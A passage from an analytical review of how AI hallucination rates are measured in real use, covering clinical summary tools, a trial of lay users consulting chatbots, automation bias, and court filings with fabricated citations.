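Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) describes a preprint by Bodanki and colleagues, who studied a tool in Epic's electronic health record software that summarizes patients' records. They studied it in a system of seven hospitals.

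The summary's title is misleading because the 12% is a share of individual statements. The researchers built an automated detector that split each summary into single clinical facts, and it flagged 11.79% of 40,452 facts in 671 summaries. That averages about seven flagged facts per summary, so probably much more than 12% of summaries contain at least one. The share of uses that led to a harmful decision is unknown and could be much lower than 12%.

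The detector also makes mistakes. It disagreed with physicians on nine of the 295 facts in a validation set (96.95% agreement). If it erred at the same rate in the main sample, the true hallucination rate would be about 9% if every error was a false alarm, or about 15% if every error was a missed hallucination. The real uncertainty is larger than this because the validation set came from only five summaries.

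Detectors can flag many outputs that aren't hallucinations. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) reports an audit of 606 flagged instances, of which only 284 (47%) were true hallucinations. Another 235 were detector errors, and the rest came from differences between sources or between versions of the guidelines. At that rate, a method that removed half of the true hallucinations would lower the flagged count by only 23%.

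A hallucination rate also doesn't count omissions. A summary can be accurate in every statement and still miss an allergy. The Epic tool used an average of 5.8% of the available notes for each patient, though this isn't necessarily a flaw, because hospital notes often repeat one another. The tool was also inconsistent. When the researchers regenerated summaries, only 37.9% of the pairs had the same meaning.

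*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* gives a much lower figure for a system in primary care in Nairobi. Evaluators found fabricated or clinically inaccurate content in 50 of 1,469 responses (3.4%, 95% interval 2.5% to 4.5%). In one, the system read "FGC" as "female genital circumcision" when the clinician meant "fair general condition". In another, it treated an oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although that is normal at Nairobi's altitude.

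The Nairobi system's 3.4% is a share of whole responses, while Epic's 11.79% is a share of single facts. The tasks and graders also differ, so the two rates can't be compared directly to judge whether the Nairobi system is three or four times as reliable. If each Nairobi response contained 20 facts, and each response counted in the 3.4% had one wrong fact, the rate per fact would be about 0.2%.

### Ordinary conversations and production traffic

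Most chatbot use is less specialized than this. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) examined 400 real conversations with 800 replies and found hallucinations in 31.4% of the replies and 40.8% of the conversations. If errors occurred independently, about 53% of conversations with two replies would contain at least one. The lower observed figure of 40.8% suggests that errors cluster in certain conversations, perhaps because some topics are harder. This is useful evidence about where errors occur, but the overall rate applies to older models.

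Developers can sample what people currently ask, as OpenAI did when it compared its models' shares of wrong claims on typical ChatGPT prompts (see the previous section). In one respect this is better evidence than any outside study, because the prompts resemble the product's actual traffic. But outsiders can't inspect the prompts or the grades, and the comparison is between whole models rather than individual mitigation methods. The share of wrong claims also doesn't show how many answers contain an error or how serious the errors are.

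OpenAI's later comparison of GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol may overstate the improvement because it used conversations that users had flagged for errors. If many of the flags were on Sol's answers, the sample includes questions that Sol got wrong by chance as well as ones it usually gets wrong. A second run of Sol would then probably make fewer errors on the same questions. The improvement may well be real, but a fair comparison would include a new run of Sol or use conversations chosen regardless of whether users had complained.

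User feedback is a poor substitute for grading. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, physicians rated 75 of 208 AI summaries (36%) negatively and the rest positively. Their complaints included length, slowness and missing information as well as hallucinations, so the 36% is not an error rate. User feedback also misses errors that users don't notice.

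A developer could test a mitigation method in real use by switching it on for a random half of users and grading a random sample of answers from each half. The question mix, search tool and date would be the same for both groups. The comparison would also show whether the method changed how users behaved, for example whether they checked fewer sources.

### When people use the model

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026) describes a randomized trial in which 1,298 people used GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, any source they liked. Each person received medical scenarios written by doctors, such as a young man with a severe headache after a night out, and had to identify possible conditions and decide what to do.

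When given the scenarios directly, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group on either measure.

The researchers inspected 30 of the conversations. According to Nature Asia (2026), participants often gave the models incomplete or incorrect information, and the models sometimes gave misleading replies. The University of Oxford, the lead author's institution, reports that small changes in wording could produce very different answers. Participants also struggled to tell good suggestions from bad ones when a reply contained both.

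These models are old, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. People may also describe a scenario they have just read less carefully than their own symptoms. Still, the 60-point gap is far larger than the gains most mitigation papers report, and raising the models' accuracy on complete scenarios from 95% to 98% would barely change it. Getting the model to ask two good follow-up questions might help users a lot, but it would not raise benchmark scores, because benchmark questions already contain the necessary details.

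Simulated users don't fully solve this problem. The Oxford trial found that simulated patients failed to predict the results with real people. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) found more hallucinations in conversations with people than in ones with simulated users, apparently because people asked for specific things like a weather forecast or a web address. But participants flagged the errors in their own conversations, while outside annotators judged the simulated ones, so part of the difference may come from the graders. HalluHard's conversations may also be unrealistic, because a language model writes the follow-up questions.

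AI assistance can also help physicians. TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* describes a ten-week pilot at Stanford in which 11 hospital physicians used a tool based on Gemini 2.5 Pro to draft summaries of patients' stays. The physicians reported less burnout and modest time savings, and the summaries had a low potential for harm. epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026) adds that the physicians used AI text in the final note for 57% of 384 discharges. They evidently didn't accept every draft, which may be part of why the pilot went well.

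One physician told Stanford University (2026) that a draft had mentioned a patient's anemia, which wasn't central to the hospital stay but was important for the patient's regular doctor. A hallucination rate doesn't count useful catches like this. The pilot included only 11 physicians, though, so it is weak evidence about rare but serious errors.

### Fewer errors, less checking

The harm from errors depends on how many of them users catch:

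uncaught error rate = error rate × (1 − share of errors caught)

The table gives an invented illustration of how a real reduction in errors could leave users worse off.

| | Answers with an error | Errors caught | Answers with an uncaught error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the method | 4% | 60% | 4% × 0.4 = 1.6% |
| After the method | 2% | 10% | 2% × 0.9 = 1.8% |

The method halves the error rate, but more errors get through because users have almost stopped looking for them. In this example, the method reduces uncaught errors only if users still catch more than 20% of errors. Checking much less may be reasonable, since checking takes time and finds fewer errors when there are fewer to find. For low-stakes questions, the time saved may be worth an extra 0.2%.

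A study at NYU Langone Health suggests that doctors can check summaries less when AI drafts them. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record-Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) tested AI-written summaries on 100 hospital admissions. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*, residents edited a smaller share of the AI summaries than of those written by physicians. But attending physicians, who reviewed the summaries afterward, found more inaccuracies in the ones that had started as AI drafts.

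The hospital is concerned about automation bias, the tendency to trust polished machine output and overlook its mistakes. But the AI drafts may have contained more errors, or errors that were harder to spot. To separate these explanations, researchers could randomly assign clinicians drafts with or without a planted error, and randomly label each draft as written by an AI or a colleague. The difference in how many planted errors clinicians corrected under each label would measure automation bias.

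Clinicians may also check less as they get used to a tool. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* compared 292 pairs of summaries at a Dutch hospital and found no significant difference in correctness. Both reviewers trusted the physician's version in 95.5% of cases and the AI version in 85.3%. But the hospital hadn't yet put the tool into routine use, so the reviewers were reading its summaries for the first time. How carefully they checked is a poor guide to how carefully a tired doctor would check after reading hundreds of summaries.

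Readers of news don't seem to check much either. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* reports that 4% of survey respondents said they always or often click from a chatbot to the original source, compared with 19% for search engines. The gap probably overstates the difference in behavior, because the 4% is a share of all respondents, and only 10% use chatbots for news in a given week. People also have to click on a search result to read the article, which isn't the same as checking it.

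The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes an extreme case from 2026, in which a Louisiana lawyer used Claude to write a brief. A law clerk found fabricated quotations in the first draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the new version without reading it. The judge then found seven quotations that were either missing from the cited decisions or misrepresented them. Asking a model to revise its draft is a mitigation method, but the lawyer used it in place of human review, which had caught fabricated quotations in the first draft.

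### Court records

Court decisions contain some of the best-documented hallucinations, because a judge has usually looked up the citation and explained what was wrong. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material. An early entry is Mata v. Avianca (2023), in which two New York lawyers cited at least six decisions that didn't exist. When the opposing side challenged the citations, the lawyers submitted copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also invented.

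The database had 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026 and, according to Vaquill AI (2026), 2,184 on 10 October, a 50% rise in under five months. This rise does not by itself show that hallucinations are becoming more common, because a running total grows as long as any new cases arrive. Keckley (2026), in *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations*, reports that the number of cases worldwide fell in both the second and third quarters of the year, though the latest quarters may be incomplete if decisions take time to reach the people who count them.

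Neither the rise nor the fall gives an error rate. The number of recorded cases is roughly

filings written with AI × share with a hallucination left in × share that a court notices and mentions × share that reaches the database

Recorded cases can rise even when filings written with AI become more reliable. For example, if the number of these filings doubles, the share containing a hallucination halves, and courts become twice as likely to notice one, recorded cases double. A fall is just as hard to interpret, because models may have improved, lawyers may be checking more carefully, or judges may have stopped commenting on hallucinations that no longer surprise them.

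The records also can't show which tools are most reliable. The Straits Times reports that ChatGPT and other mainstream chatbots appear most often, and that the data suggest specialized legal tools are more reliable. But far more people use ChatGPT, including people without a lawyer, who may be less able to check citations. People without a lawyer accounted for 60% of the US cases in an analysis by the company LawDistrict, according to Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026).

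Direct tests of the specialized tools are more informative. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* cites a 2025 study by Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford, which found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% for legal research tools that use retrieval. Those figures describe older versions of the products, so they are now mainly of historical interest. The newer Harvey LAB-AA benchmark can't be used to update them because it doesn't check case citations.

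Court records also overrepresent errors that are easy to catch. LawDistrict classified 53% of 3,609 errors as invented citations, 26% as misrepresentations of real cases and 20% as false quotations. A clerk can find out in a minute that a case doesn't exist, but has to read a real case to see that a brief misrepresents it, so misrepresentations are probably undercounted. On HalluHard, web search removed most invented references but left many citations that didn't support the claim. If legal tools follow the same pattern, the number of recorded cases could fall sharply while many less obvious errors remain.

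The database's definition focuses on the parties, but judges can make the same mistakes. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) recounts that in October 2026 a US appeals court removed a Mississippi judge from a case after a law clerk used AI to draft an order that cited a nonexistent decision and included invented passages of legislation. An average error rate would hardly reflect such serious consequences from a single document.

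### Why test and field results differ

Measured error rates depend heavily on the mix of questions. In the EBU study, 48% of responses about whether Trump was starting a trade war had a significant issue other than sourcing, compared with 9% of responses about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. With the same assistants, a test split evenly between questions like these would give a rate of about 29%, while one with 10% of the harder kind would give 13%. Google objected that queries like those in the NPR experiment are rare. That is a fair objection to using the result as an overall error rate, but rare questions can still matter. Researchers can report results for each type of question so that readers can weight them according to their own use.

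Long conversations give a model more chances to build on its own mistakes. In the study of authentic conversations, only nine of the 251 hallucinated replies contradicted something earlier in the conversation, but the conversations averaged two exchanges, which left little to contradict. A method tested on single questions or very short chats may fail in long conversations.

Facts also change after someone writes the answer key. When broadcasters asked "Who is the Pope?" in late May 2025, some responses from ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini named Francis, who had died in April. One Copilot response named him as Pope and also gave the date of his death. Copilot also relied on a 2006 BBC article to say that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford. SimpleQA requires answers that don't change, so a method could do very well on it without being any better at recognizing old information.

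Deployed systems depend on tools that a benchmark may replace with something simpler. Suzgun and colleagues attribute over 70% of the chatbots' errors on news questions to retrieval failures, in which the system found the wrong source or nothing relevant. Accuracy was 79% in Hindi and 89–91% in the other languages, and the models answering Hindi questions cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. A mitigation method that improved how models read their sources would not help much with these errors. Its benefit could also change whenever a company altered its search engine, even with the same model.

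Users introduce errors of their own. When Suzgun and colleagues slightly altered the facts in their questions, accuracy fell from 88–96% to 19–70%, and the most vulnerable model accepted the false premise 64% of the time. The researchers planted these errors, so the results don't show how often real users make them. Spotting a false premise wasn't enough, since the model that spotted the most (80%) ranked second in accuracy, behind one that spotted 59% but was better at finding the right answer anyway. A test of a method for this problem should therefore measure both how often a model spots false premises and how often it answers correctly.

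Finally, most tests weight all errors equally, though some harm users more than others. In the cardiology audit, experts confirmed 59 entries as hallucinations. About 42% concerned numerical thresholds and 24% the strength or logic of a recommendation. Only six (10%) involved a fabricated attribution, which the researchers consider the most dangerous type clinically. Eliminating all six would lower the error count by a tenth, but correcting half of the threshold errors would lower it by a fifth and so appear twice as effective.
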